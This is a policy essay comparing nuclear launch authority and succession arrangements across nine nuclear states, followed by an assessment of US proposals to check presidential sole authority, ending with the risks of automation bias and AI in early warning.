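*Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) argued that American planners designed the launch procedure to remove obstacles to a president's order rather than to make anyone deliberate. The French president does not have to consult anyone before ordering a launch either. France moved to direct presidential elections in 1962 partly because the president would hold this power.

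The United States and France differ in what happens immediately after the president orders a launch. In the United States, an officer at the Pentagon compares a code. In France, according to people familiar with the system, the general who heads the president's personal military staff confirms the order by entering his own code. The chief of the defence staff then makes sure the forces carry out the order the president gave, while a security chain, which usually includes a special gendarmerie unit, checks this separately. The general could therefore hold up a launch at the outset by withholding his code, but his job is to confirm that the president gave the order, not to judge it, and he would be defying the person he works for every day.

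The United States and France both have a published line of succession. The American vice president has a code card and a copy of the nuclear football. Since 1980 one cabinet member has stayed away from events such as the State of the Union address, so that an attack cannot kill everyone in the line. Lewis and Tertrais doubt whether an unelected cabinet secretary could legitimately decide the fate of tens of millions of people. In France the president of the Senate takes over from the president. If the prime minister is also gone, defence powers pass to the defence minister and then to other ministers in a set order. French presidents may also have named a secret "last resort" authority.

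In North Korea, a 2013 law allowed only the supreme commander of the army to give the final order to use nuclear weapons. A law of September 2022 placed the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the president of state affairs. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* interpreted this as moving the decision from the military to the national level, where political factors would count for more. Kim Jong Un holds both posts, so the change did not add anyone who could stop him from ordering a launch.

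North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026, and the government published the full text that November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Kim can now dismiss members of parliament and veto its decisions (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*), and parliament can no longer remove him. An American or French president who becomes unfit will still face a term limit, but only death or a coup seems likely to end the tenure of Kim, who was in his early forties in 2026.

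### The Russian briefcases

Russian doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The revision Vladimir Putin signed in November 2024 kept this rule but widened the circumstances for use. They now include reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones towards Russia, where the 2020 version mentioned only ballistic missiles. More kinds of warning, any of which can be false, could therefore lead to a decision to launch.

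Russia's president and defence minister each have a briefcase called the Cheget, and the chief of the General Staff probably has one too. The Cheget is a communication device connected to a dedicated network that became fully operational in 1985, whereas the American "nuclear football" holds plans. The three men together prepare a "permission command". The General Staff, which holds the launch codes, then sends the order to the forces.

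It is unclear whether Russia's defence minister and chief of the General Staff can block a launch ordered by the president. Blair reported that until 1991 the president and the defence minister had to send separate codes, which the chief of the General Staff combined with his own. If that is still so, Russia has a three-person rule at the highest level of command, which the United States does not. But the codes may only prove identity, in which case the Russian president has sole authority.

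The opposite danger is that the generals could launch without the president. Lewis and Tertrais describe the briefcases as neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. According to Blair, the political leaders had the right to use the weapons, but the General Staff and the commanders together had the ability to launch them.

If the Russian president cannot serve, the prime minister takes over. Boris Yeltsin handed his powers to Viktor Chernomyrdin for about a day in November 1996, during heart surgery. But the formal rules may be a poor guide to who decides. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, could have used nuclear weapons without the approval of Vladimir Putin, then his prime minister, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows the answer.

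### British deputies and sealed letters

Official British texts are clear that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Two senior Cabinet Office officials, one civilian and one military, must authenticate the order. Two officers at the Northwood headquarters near London check it again, as do two people at every later stage.

The historian Peter Hennessy surmised that Britain's chief of the defence staff must also add his codes before a launch order can be sent. Former officials vigorously denied this to Lewis and Tertrais. Britain has sole authority if the officials are right and something close to a two-person rule if Hennessy is. Lewis and Tertrais group Britain with the parliamentary states, where they think the decision would not in practice be one person's, yet their table records no collective deliberation for Britain.

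Britain is small enough for one attack to destroy its government, so the prime minister names up to three ministers as nuclear deputies, in a secret order. The government dropped the practice after the Cold War and revived it in 2001. A deputy might not make the same decision as the prime minister. Denis Healey, who was defence secretary and a nuclear deputy in the 1960s, told the BBC in 2008 that he would have found it very difficult to agree to use a nuclear weapon.

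Since 1972 each British prime minister has written a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the four submarines. The commander opens it only after concluding that the prime minister and the deputies can no longer give orders. Past prime ministers have had four options: to retaliate, not to retaliate, to leave the choice to the commander, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. A commander needs no code from London to carry out an instruction to retaliate.

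A British prime minister writes the letter of last resort calmly and without a deadline, which removes the haste that makes launch on warning dangerous. But the writer cannot know who will attack, why, or whether the war will still be going on. Nobody else reads the letter, so a prime minister who was ill or drunk when writing it would leave an unsound order in the safe. The commander also has to judge, from inside a submarine, whether the British state still exists. The officers of B-59 had to make a similar judgement in 1962, and several seem to have got it wrong.

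### How fear of a first strike changes who can launch

If killing a leader with sole launch authority would prevent retaliation, an enemy has a reason to try it at the start of a war. Specialists call such an attack a decapitation strike, and the risk of one gives the leader a reason to launch before it happens.

*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (38 North, 2022) described five ways Kim could deal with this problem.

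| Model | What happens if Kim is cut off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared earlier | He stays the obvious target, and the plan cannot adapt |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or may not retaliate |
| Delegation | Officers work out the details of an order he has already given | He may give the order too late, or too early out of fear |
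| Predelegation | Commanders may launch under stated conditions | Commanders who know little may launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Commanders control only short-range weapons | The same risk of mistakes, confined to a few units |

The British deputies are an example of devolution. The letters of last resort are closer to the automatic model, unless they leave the choice to the submarine commander, in which case they are a form of predelegation.

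The United States limited predelegation during the Cold War. From 1965 to 1992 the head of NORAD could use low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory, but only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Britain's Strike Command, which ran the country's bombers, had standing authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it could not reach the prime minister or any deputy. A mistake under the NORAD rule would have exploded a small warhead over North America, while one under the British rule could have sent bombers to the Soviet Union.

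Predelegation can raise the total risk even when it works as a deterrent. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a 0.1% chance a year of attacking the leadership, and that predelegation halves it. If ten commanders hold the authority and each has a 0.01% yearly chance of using it wrongly, the total rises to 0.15%. With four commanders it would fall slightly, to 0.09%. The result depends on how many people hold the authority, how often they err and how well predelegation deters an attack, and nobody has good figures for the last two.

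### Perimeter

In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, a compromise between predelegation and fully automatic launch. Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could destroy their command posts within minutes. Designers considered a fully automatic version but never built it, although popular accounts describe Perimeter as a "dead hand" that fires by itself.

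Perimeter can send a launch order only under three conditions:

- the Kremlin or the General Staff has switched it on
- there have been confirmed nuclear explosions on Russian territory
- its officers have lost all contact with the political and military leadership

The duty officers can then launch rockets that broadcast the order to the surviving forces. The United States had comparable rockets until 1991. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

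Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought the system made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait for the first explosion instead of deciding immediately on a warning that may be false. This advantage depends on the leader trusting the system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly have deterred an American attack on the Soviet leadership at the time.

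The conditions are also less independent than they look. An accident near Moscow during a crisis, like the one Stern imagined at Omaha, could have caused both an explosion and a loss of contact while Perimeter was switched on. The last safeguard would then have been a few officers in a bunker who also mistook the accident for an attack.

### North Korea's law of 2022 and the revision of 2026

Under North Korea's 2022 law, if an attack by hostile forces puts the nuclear command system "in danger", a strike follows "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. According to 38 North's 2022 analysis, this most likely meant an order from Kim that units would carry out without review by surviving leaders. People would still transmit the order, since the law also provides for a command organisation to assist him throughout.

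North Korea's launch condition, danger to the command system, is much looser than Perimeter's because it requires neither a nuclear explosion nor Kim's death. A conventional strike on a bunker could meet it, and so might a false report of one. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on North Korean leaders and missile launchers, so officers in Pyongyang have a reason to believe such a report.

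The new Article 89 of North Korea's constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may" delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. In May 2026, several outlets reported that the constitution now required automatic retaliation, including Fox News in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*. But that wording came from a law passed almost four years earlier, as Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* shows.

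Specialists disagree about how much this changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) described the constitutional article as North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. The institute linked the article to South Korean strike plans and to the spread of weapons across mobile launchers, whose crews might lose contact with Pyongyang. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) called it highly probable that the article only made public what planners had arranged years before. Both accounts can be right, because a government may first announce a plan long after making it.

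The historian Andrei Lankov, quoted in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, called the killing of Iran's leaders in early 2026 "the wake-up call". North Korea's parliament met about three weeks after the attack on Iran began, so the war may have affected the delegation clause, but it cannot explain a law passed in 2022. In 2019 Lewis and Tertrais thought that Britain and Russia were probably the only states with known predelegation. North Korea has now given itself the legal option to predelegate. It is doubtful that Kim would use it, because he has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did.

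### Committees with one dominant member

India, Pakistan, Israel and China each involve several senior people in the launch decision. A committee adds protection only if its members can disagree with the leader and affect the decision.

In India only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use. The prime minister chairs it, and the other members are reportedly senior ministers and the national security adviser, all chosen by the prime minister. The armed forces' 2017 doctrine leaves the final decision "solely" to the prime minister, so the council only advises. The national security adviser may matter more, since a prime minister may be unable to release weapons without the adviser's help, according to the political scientist Vipin Narang. In 2019 the government created a chief of defence staff to advise the authority. These arrangements probably help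 in a slow crisis, since India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and need not decide within minutes.

In Israel, the prime minister probably needs the defence minister's agreement to launch. The arrangements date from 1967, and the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that they also required the agreement of the army chief of staff. Prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, which would remove the check unless somebody else stands in. They can also replace a defence minister who objects. Benjamin Netanyahu replaced Yoav Gallant in November 2024 after open disagreements over the war in Gaza. The procedure for replacing an incapacitated prime minister works better. When Ariel Sharon fell into a coma in January 2006, Ehud Olmert became acting prime minister the same night.

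Pakistan's committee is the most elaborate. Under a 2010 law it had nine members, five ministers and four officers, and the prime minister chaired it. Members were to seek consensus and, failing that, decide by majority. Lewis and Tertrais concluded that the military held the majority when the committee met to decide on use, but by their own count there were at most five officers, including the head of the Strategic Plans Division, to five civilians. The officers' strength lay in voting together, since four of them needed only one minister's support to win a vote of nine.

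In November 2025 the 27th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, according to Gulf News' *How Pakistan Army Chief Asim Munir gets expanded powers*. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that he outranks the heads of the navy and air force, formerly his equals, and has full command of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear weapons. A new officer, the commander of the National Strategic Command, oversees the nuclear command and reports through the army, according to *Pakistan Army*, a briefing by the European Union Agency for Asylum. The Express Tribune reports that this commander must be an army general, that the prime minister can reappoint him on Munir's recommendation, and that no court can hear a challenge to the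 appointment.

Pakistan's prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, but the officers on it now answer to one man. A former official has described an enabling code divided among three people, which protects against a rogue officer but much less against the commander of all three. The earlier succession plan, under which authority would pass through six civilians before reaching an officer, may fail in a crisis in which the army controls the weapons and the communications.

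China's Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces, but it does not decide by majority vote because the constitution gives its chairman overall responsibility for its work. Lewis and Tertrais thought in 2019 that Xi Jinping would probably make a launch decision alone, because he was the only civilian among the commission's seven members. They said the party's top committee might have a formal say if there were time.

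The Central Military Commission (CMC) formed in 2022 had Xi and six officers, five of whom have since lost their posts. Li Shangfu and Miao Hua were the first to lose them, and He Weidong, a vice chairman, followed in October 2025. Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, head of the joint staff, came under investigation in January 2026. The army's newspaper accused them of having "seriously undermined the authority and image of the CMC leadership", according to TRT World's *Inside Xi’s purge of China’s top generals and the battle for control*. Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reported that the legislature removed both in August. Zhang Shengmin, the only one of the six still in post, joined the Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*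 (2026).

A general who has seen Xi remove five colleagues is unlikely to contradict him. In the reliability handbook's terms, his dependence on Xi is probably close to complete, so two members would be little more reliable than one. Liu's removal also affects the transmission of orders, because his department would pass them from the commission to the missile units. New officers in that chain might obey faster to prove their loyalty, or hesitate because they are unsure of the procedure. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, asked how much autonomy Xi still allows the armed forces. Many analysts had assumed that this autonomy was part of a tacit bargain with the party.

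The purge also makes a gap in authority more dangerous. The premier ranks just below Xi in protocol but does not sit on the commission, and its only vice chairman is a career political officer who ran its anti-corruption work. Lewis and Tertrais expected the sudden loss of a Chinese leader to set off a succession crisis. Such a crisis would matter more now than when China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, because missile submarines now patrol and, according to the Pentagon, China is moving towards launch on warning.

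### What nine secretive cases can prove

No state has launched a nuclear weapon since 1945, so the outcomes cannot show which arrangement is safest. Counting from each state's first weapon, the four states with some collective body have about 180 years of experience and the other five about 320. By the 3/n rule, the record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% in the first group and 0.9% in the second, and these limits differ only because the groups have different numbers of years. Even if sole authority carried a risk of 0.1% a year and committees halved it, no launches would be the most likely result in both groups.

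States that give launch decisions to a committee also differ in other ways from states that give them to one person. India keeps its forces at lower readiness than the United States or Russia do, and its neighbours have smaller arsenals than those two countries. Pakistan's army has dominated its politics for decades. If either India or Pakistan had a better record, researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to its committee.

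Secrecy makes it hard to decide which group a state belongs to. Russia would change groups if its three codes amount to consent, and so would Britain if Hennessy is right about the chief of the defence staff. States can also use published rules to send messages to an enemy. During the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, and hours later the defence minister denied that any meeting had taken place. The announcement may have been a warning to India and Washington rather than part of a decision.

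The comparison provides some evidence against one argument for sole authority, that deterrence needs a leader who can act alone. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that potential adversaries regard the parliamentary systems as less credible. India and Pakistan each treat the other's weapons as usable, even though committees have a role in both countries' launch decisions. This evidence is weaker for the United States and Russia because their land-based missiles are vulnerable, their war plans include launching within minutes, and no state with a working committee has tried to meet that deadline.

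## Proposals to reduce dependence on one person

American reformers have tried since the early 1970s to give someone besides the president a say in the use of nuclear weapons. They disagree about who that should be, and most of their proposals cover only a first strike by the United States. None has become law or official policy, partly because the president's sole authority has able defenders.

### The case for sole authority

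Wellerstein, who thinks sole authority is dangerous whoever holds it, listed four arguments in its favour: speed, deterrence, decisiveness and civilian control. Two other political writers made a fuller defence in 2019, Brendan Green in Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* and Rachel Whitlark in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*

The argument from speed is that a missile attack can leave a leader only minutes to respond. Wellerstein accepts that anyone who believes in launching under attack must take it seriously, and he thinks it is especially strong for India and Pakistan. It does not apply to a strike that a president starts in peacetime, because there is no deadline. Green describes a case in between, in which North Korea is about to fire its missiles and the president wants to destroy them first. He argues that the time needed to get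 past a veto in Congress or the Supreme Court "could spell doom". But such a strike would rest entirely on intelligence about what an enemy was going to do. Blair, who wanted to end first use, thought a president should demand unassailable intelligence before ordering one, and cited the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a reason to doubt that it would be available.

Sole authority may also deter enemies better than shared authority. If a launch needs several people's consent, an enemy may hope that one of them will refuse, or may try to kill one of them. Whitlark adds that allies who lost confidence in American protection might build their own nuclear weapons.

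Green's best evidence that shared authority has drawbacks comes from the Soviet Union. Late in the Cold War, Soviet officers doubted that their command system would survive an American attack, partly because several people had to authorise a launch. The government bought extra missiles and warning equipment to compensate. The generals pressed for a greater ability to launch on warning, and the dispute contributed to the removal of Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov as chief of the General Staff. The CIA learned of the arrangement in 1977. Brzezinski told Carter that the Soviet Union might find it very hard to launch under attack unless the three men concerned were always in touch, with "no separate vacations". Green argues that such discoveries led the Carter administration to adopt a more aggressive nuclear posture.

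The episode is good evidence that an enemy can notice shared authority and plan around it. The damage done by sharing authority is harder to judge, because Green attributes part of the Soviet worry to technical weaknesses. The Soviet case is also weak evidence about proposals in which authority returns to one person when the others cannot be reached.

One argument for sole authority is that only a single person can make a decision this serious. Wellerstein treats this as a version of Plato's claim that a ship needs one captain, and replies that Plato used the claim to justify dictatorship, while many states manage perfectly well without a dictator.

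Sole authority was originally meant to ensure civilian control, at a time when presidents were more cautious about the bomb than their generals. Wellerstein supports civilian control but points out that requiring two civilians to agree would preserve it. Green thinks the president has the best claim to decide because no other official in the chain has won a national election. That is a strong argument against giving a veto to a general or an appointed secretary, but a weak one against giving it to the vice president, who is elected on the same ticket.

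Green also argues that new rules would do little good. Officers would probably resist an order given outside a crisis, and he expects that it would be more likely to cause a "soft coup" than a nuclear strike. One former submarine captain has said that he would have insisted on confirmation and a justification before launching in peacetime. In a crisis, Green doubts that any law would stop a determined president. Dwight Eisenhower privately told members of Congress that he would act without them in a real emergency, and he gave allies practical control of American weapons despite the Atomic Energy Act.

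If officers would stop a bad order anyway, Wellerstein asks, "why not formalize it?" An informal veto breaches civilian control because it leaves soldiers to overrule an elected civilian on their own judgement. Eisenhower's example shows that a law is easy to evade when nothing physical enforces it. Kennedy later dealt with the custody problem by ordering coded locks. A rule requiring a second person's consent would likewise be harder to evade if the war room needed that person's code to assemble a valid launch order.

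Green suspects that reformers were reacting to Donald Trump, since he saw little interest in the subject under Barack Obama. He argues that changing the system because of one president would look partisan and set a bad precedent. Some reformers clearly did have Trump in mind, but the main bill in Congress dates from Obama's presidency, as Whitlark notes, and the first such bills date from Richard Nixon's. MacDonald's *No President Should Have the Unchecked Authority to Start a Nuclear War* (2021) argued that sole authority is a problem even when nobody doubts the president's mental state.

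Whitlark proposes teaching new leaders about nuclear strategy, rehearsing decisions with them, and having the defence secretary and attorney general discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime. Even John F. Kennedy, who was well informed, balked on learning that a single Soviet missile striking near an American city might kill 600,000 people. Kimball describes another option, which would require the president to consult senior advisers without being bound by what they say. These steps would cost little and would probably improve decisions, but a president could still ignore all the advice.

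### Consent from Congress

The proposals that go further can be compared by what would happen under each if a president ordered a first strike in peacetime, if a false warning left minutes to decide, or if a real attack were under way.

In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums introduced a measure to forbid first use without prior authorisation from Congress. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first should need the approval of a majority of a 14-member congressional committee. Its members would be four leaders of the House and Senate, plus the chair and senior minority member of five committees on defence, foreign affairs and atomic energy. Because each majority-party member would have a minority counterpart, each party would always have seven seats, and the eight votes needed would have to include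 at least one from the opposition.

Stone's wording, as Wellerstein quotes it, has no fallback for members who can't be reached, so each of them would in effect count as a vote against. This would rarely matter if officials could reach each member in 80% of emergencies, independently of the others, because at least eight would then be available about 99% of the time. Getting them to agree would be harder, and Wellerstein fears that even asking them could set off an international crisis.

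Wellerstein also mentions a later analysis of Stone's plan that found the opposite weakness, that a committee might approve more strikes than the plan's supporters expect. Congress has often been willing to let presidents wage war, and some of its members are more warlike than the president. The committee would still be a serious obstacle to a sudden, unprovoked strike, but it would not guard against a false warning. A president who believed that enemy missiles were in the air would think the enemy had struck first and see no need to ask for approval.

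The best-known current proposal is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in January 2025. A House bill of the same name followed a day later. The legislation would ban federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have first confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies.

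The confirmation clause would give these two officials a new check, including during a false alarm. The strength of that check depends on whether missiles in flight count as a nuclear strike, which the bill does not settle. If the two officials had to wait for an explosion, the law would in effect end launch on warning. If they could rely on satellites and radars, a convincing false alarm would mislead them too. The bill has no fallback if both are dead or unreachable, though whoever took over their posts could presumably confirm the attack.

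Under the bill, the president could respond without asking anyone once officials had confirmed a strike. Wellerstein asks whether a nuclear attack by terrorists, or a single missile from a small state, would give the president a "blank check". The bill does not require the president to target the country that attacked.

Blair, in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, worried that a president might use nuclear weapons unwisely years after a declaration of war. Requiring express authorisation reduces that danger, unless Congress words the authorisation broadly. Critics doubt that Congress would authorise a strike at all. It last declared war in 1942, and Whitlark doubts that any president could win its approval for nuclear use even with unlimited time. Wellerstein thinks nobody who supports such bills expects Congress ever to approve a strike. The bill is therefore close to a ban on first use in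 practice. Supporters of no first use would welcome that, but opponents may see it as a way to avoid a debate they are winning.

A president might also refuse to obey a law restricting first use. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, told Blair that there are strong arguments that Congress has the power to pass one, but that the Justice Department would probably disagree. A president could sign the bill while reserving a constitutional right to ignore it, as George W. Bush did with limits on interrogation in 2005. Courts generally leave such disputes to the president and Congress. The law would still help an officer who wanted to refuse an order, because a first strike that Congress had banned would be much easier to recognise as illegal.

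The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act is unlikely to pass. After chairing the 2017 Senate hearing, Bob Corker told reporters that he did not see a legislative solution, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The 2019 version of the bill had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate. In 2025 Senator Ed Markey drafted an amendment, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes*, to add the same rule to the annual defence bill. As of June 2026, the Senate bill had not moved since it went to committee on the day it was introduced, according to Congress Docket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

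### Consent from officials within quick reach

A few officials could review a launch order much faster than Congress could. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed that two cabinet officers certify any order for first use. The defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do this, which would reduce the risk that nobody is available.

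Betts and Waxman wanted to protect the president's authority as well as limit it. Under the present system a president might launch without enough thought, but officers might also refuse a proper order because they doubted it. Certificates from two cabinet officers would reassure them, and officers who refused an order without certificates would be "on firm legal footing". The certificates would also help to expose a forged order from a rogue aide or a hacker. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply published within days, defended the existing system on the grounds that it had helped to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years.

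The certificates would not be required when the country was under attack. This addresses the complaint that they would slow a response, but it also exempts the most likely cause of an unsound order, a false warning. The president could mistake the warning for a real attack and launch without either certificate.

Even for a first strike, neither the defence secretary nor the attorney general would have to consider whether the order was wise. The defence secretary would confirm only where it came from, and the attorney general only that it was legal. Wellerstein doubts that the legal test would stop many orders, since American lawyers already consider many nuclear strikes legal. Blair preferred a stronger version, in which the defence secretary would have to agree that the strike served the national interest.

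Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, pointed out that the president can dismiss cabinet officers, and so could respond to a refusal by firing people until someone agreed. They proposed that an order should need the consent of the next two people in the presidential line of succession, normally the vice president and the speaker of the House, because the president cannot fire either of them.

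One proposal would have the president and two officials in the line of succession decide together on any use of nuclear weapons, including retaliation. The president would choose a strike plan and the other two would vote yes or no, so the three would not have to negotiate over targets. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession so that the war room can quickly find a new president, and the war room could use the same system to call the two officials. If it could reach only one of them in time, the president and that person would decide. If it could reach neither, the president would decide alone, as now.

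The fallback means that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the vice president and speaker. But an officer in the war room would have to judge when to stop trying to reach them, possibly while the president was on the line demanding to go ahead.

In the 2018 version of the plan, the two officials would judge whether the president was mentally fit and whether the attack was lawful. In MacDonald's later description, they could also refuse if they thought a nuclear war unwise. This is a big improvement, because a healthy president who had badly misjudged a crisis would pass both of the original tests.

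The choice of officials has drawbacks. The speaker often belongs to the opposing party, which makes the check more independent but could lead an enemy to expect a refusal. If either official died, the next in line would be the president pro tempore of the Senate. By custom this is the majority party's longest-serving senator, who is often over 80 and so at higher risk of age-related impairment than most presidents. The president pro tempore could only block a launch, not start one.

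A president could adopt this plan without Congress. Gronlund and Wright urged Joe Biden to do so in *Presidents do have limits on nuclear use but need more*, and Gronlund made the case again in *Memorandum for the President*, dated 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's second inauguration. Any later president could cancel the plan just as easily, but doing so would at least alert senior officers that something had changed.

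### Waiting until an attack lands

In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Blair distinguished the risk that a president might start a nuclear war without cause from the risk that the launch procedure might push a president into retaliating in haste. He thought that requiring others to consent to a launch could help with the first problem but not the second, because the people sharing the decision would still lack the time and information to make it well.

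Giving the vice president and speaker two minutes to vote would cut the president's time to deliberate from about seven minutes to five, and all three would rely on the same warning. Suppose two-thirds of people would launch on a false warning, roughly the share who did so in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation. If each decision had high dependence on the previous one, as the reliability handbook defines it, all three would agree to launch about 46% of the time.

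Blair proposed that the United States stop planning, training and exercising for launch on warning. Leaders would evacuate while a suspected attack was on its way. The president, or a successor, would wait until nuclear weapons had exploded and then take days or weeks to choose a response, without needing anyone else's consent. The United States could take its silo-based missiles off alert or scrap them. Gronlund and colleagues also wanted the United States to launch only after a nuclear explosion on American or allied territory had been confirmed.

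Waiting out an attack before retaliating would remove the danger from a false warning. A real attack would destroy many US silo-based missiles, but the submarines at sea, which carry most of the warheads, would survive. The harder problem is getting orders to them. Blair thought the existing command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, so it would be dangerous to end launch on warning before rebuilding the network. He wanted to raise yearly spending on command and warning systems from about $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more.

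Blair cites a 2019 report from a Pentagon think tank which argued that the risk of a president over-reacting in a hurry makes a first strike less attractive to Russia. But submarines and a command system that Russia could not destroy could also deter a first strike, while there is no comparable substitute for the time needed to check a false alarm.

Blair also wanted to end first use. If the government kept that option, he proposed that ten senior members of Congress vote on any first strike, with the speaker and the president pro tempore standing in for them in an emergency. The defence secretary and attorney general, or their deputies, would then have to agree. He also proposed routing orders through the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of STRATCOM, who could intercept an illegitimate order before it reached the crews.

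### Medical assessment of leaders

Medical examinations could identify an unfit leader before a crisis, earlier than any of these rules would take effect. David Owen has argued for independent medical assessment of candidates before they take office. In 2017 and 2020 Jamie Raskin, a Democratic representative from Maryland, proposed a commission that would include doctors and could examine a president at Congress's request.

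Raskin's bills relied on the 25th Amendment to the constitution, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet, or of another body that Congress sets up, declare the president unable to serve. The vice president takes over at once. If the president disputes the finding, Congress decides, and keeping the president out of power takes a two-thirds vote of both houses. Whitlark considers the amendment the right remedy for a president who gives a clearly illegal order. Gronlund and colleagues reply that there would probably be no time to use it after the order had gone out.

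Medical examinations would miss some impaired leaders and wrongly find some healthy ones unfit. As an illustration, if 20 of 1,000 examined leaders were impaired, and doctors detected 80% of impairments and wrongly diagnosed 5% of healthy leaders, they would find 16 impaired leaders and 49 healthy ones unfit. About three in four findings of unfitness would therefore be wrong. Requiring a second, fully independent assessment to agree would cut the wrong findings to about two, but the doctors would miss about seven of the 20 impaired leaders instead of four. Real assessors would also face political pressure, and an opposition party would have strong reason to publicise a doubtful result.

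A medical examination could prevent a peacetime strike by a leader with dementia, if someone acted on the result. It would not detect a leader who was sober when examined but drunk a month later, or change how a healthy leader responded to a false warning. The table compares the proposals, with sole authority for reference.

| Arrangement | First strike ordered in peacetime | False warning with minutes to decide | Real attack |
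|---|---|---|---|
| Sole authority, as now | Goes ahead unless officers refuse | Goes ahead if the president believes the warning | President can respond at once |
| Stone's committee | Needs 8 of 14 congressional leaders | No check | No change |
| Restricting First Use Act | Needs a declaration of war that authorises it | Two officials must first confirm a nuclear strike | Response waits for their confirmation |
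| Betts and Waxman's certificates | Needs two cabinet officers, whom the president can dismiss | No check | No change |
| Gronlund and colleagues' two successors | Needs the vice president and speaker | Needs whichever of them the war room can reach | The same, or the president alone |
| Blair's end to launch on warning | No effect, without his separate rules on first use | No launch, because nothing lands | Response comes later, and many silo-based missiles are lost |
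| Medical assessment | Helps only with a lasting impairment that doctors have found | No check | No change |

The strongest checks on a peacetime strike do little to prevent a launch on a false warning, and waiting for impact does not stop a president who wants to strike first, so a government worried about both would need two reforms. Combining Gronlund and colleagues' rule with an end to launch on warning would also make their fallback less troubling, because the war room would have more time to find the vice president and speaker.

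### Automation as an answer to human error

Some strategists would use automation to make up for human limits. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new missiles were leaving American leaders so little time to decide that the United States might need its own automated response system, one that went further than the Soviet Perimeter system. Alcohol, panic and fatigue do not affect software, and it can compare thousands of sensor readings in a second. An automated system could still retaliate if an enemy killed the president.

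Automation can also play a smaller role, with AI analysing warnings and a person deciding. But people tend to follow a machine's advice even when they can see evidence against it, which is called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events that needed a response. Those with a highly reliable aid noticed only 59% of such events when the aid failed to mention them. When the aid gave wrong advice, they usually followed it, although their other instruments contradicted it.

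Trained crews can make the same mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The operators could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide. Operators of a better warning system than Petrov's would get less practice at doubting it.

Many alarms would still be false with better warning software, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 0.1% in any year and a convincing false alarm happens once in ten years. About 99% of convincing alarms will then be false. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, half of the convincing alarms would still be false. Officers who received one of these false alarms would have spent their careers watching the system give correct answers. In a severe crisis, a real attack is more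 likely, which makes any alarm more credible but also makes people readier to believe a false one.

Section 1638 of America's defence act for fiscal 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. According to Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, it protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the section's heading as a "sense of Congress", a phrase that normally introduces a statement of opinion without penalties. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the policy, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

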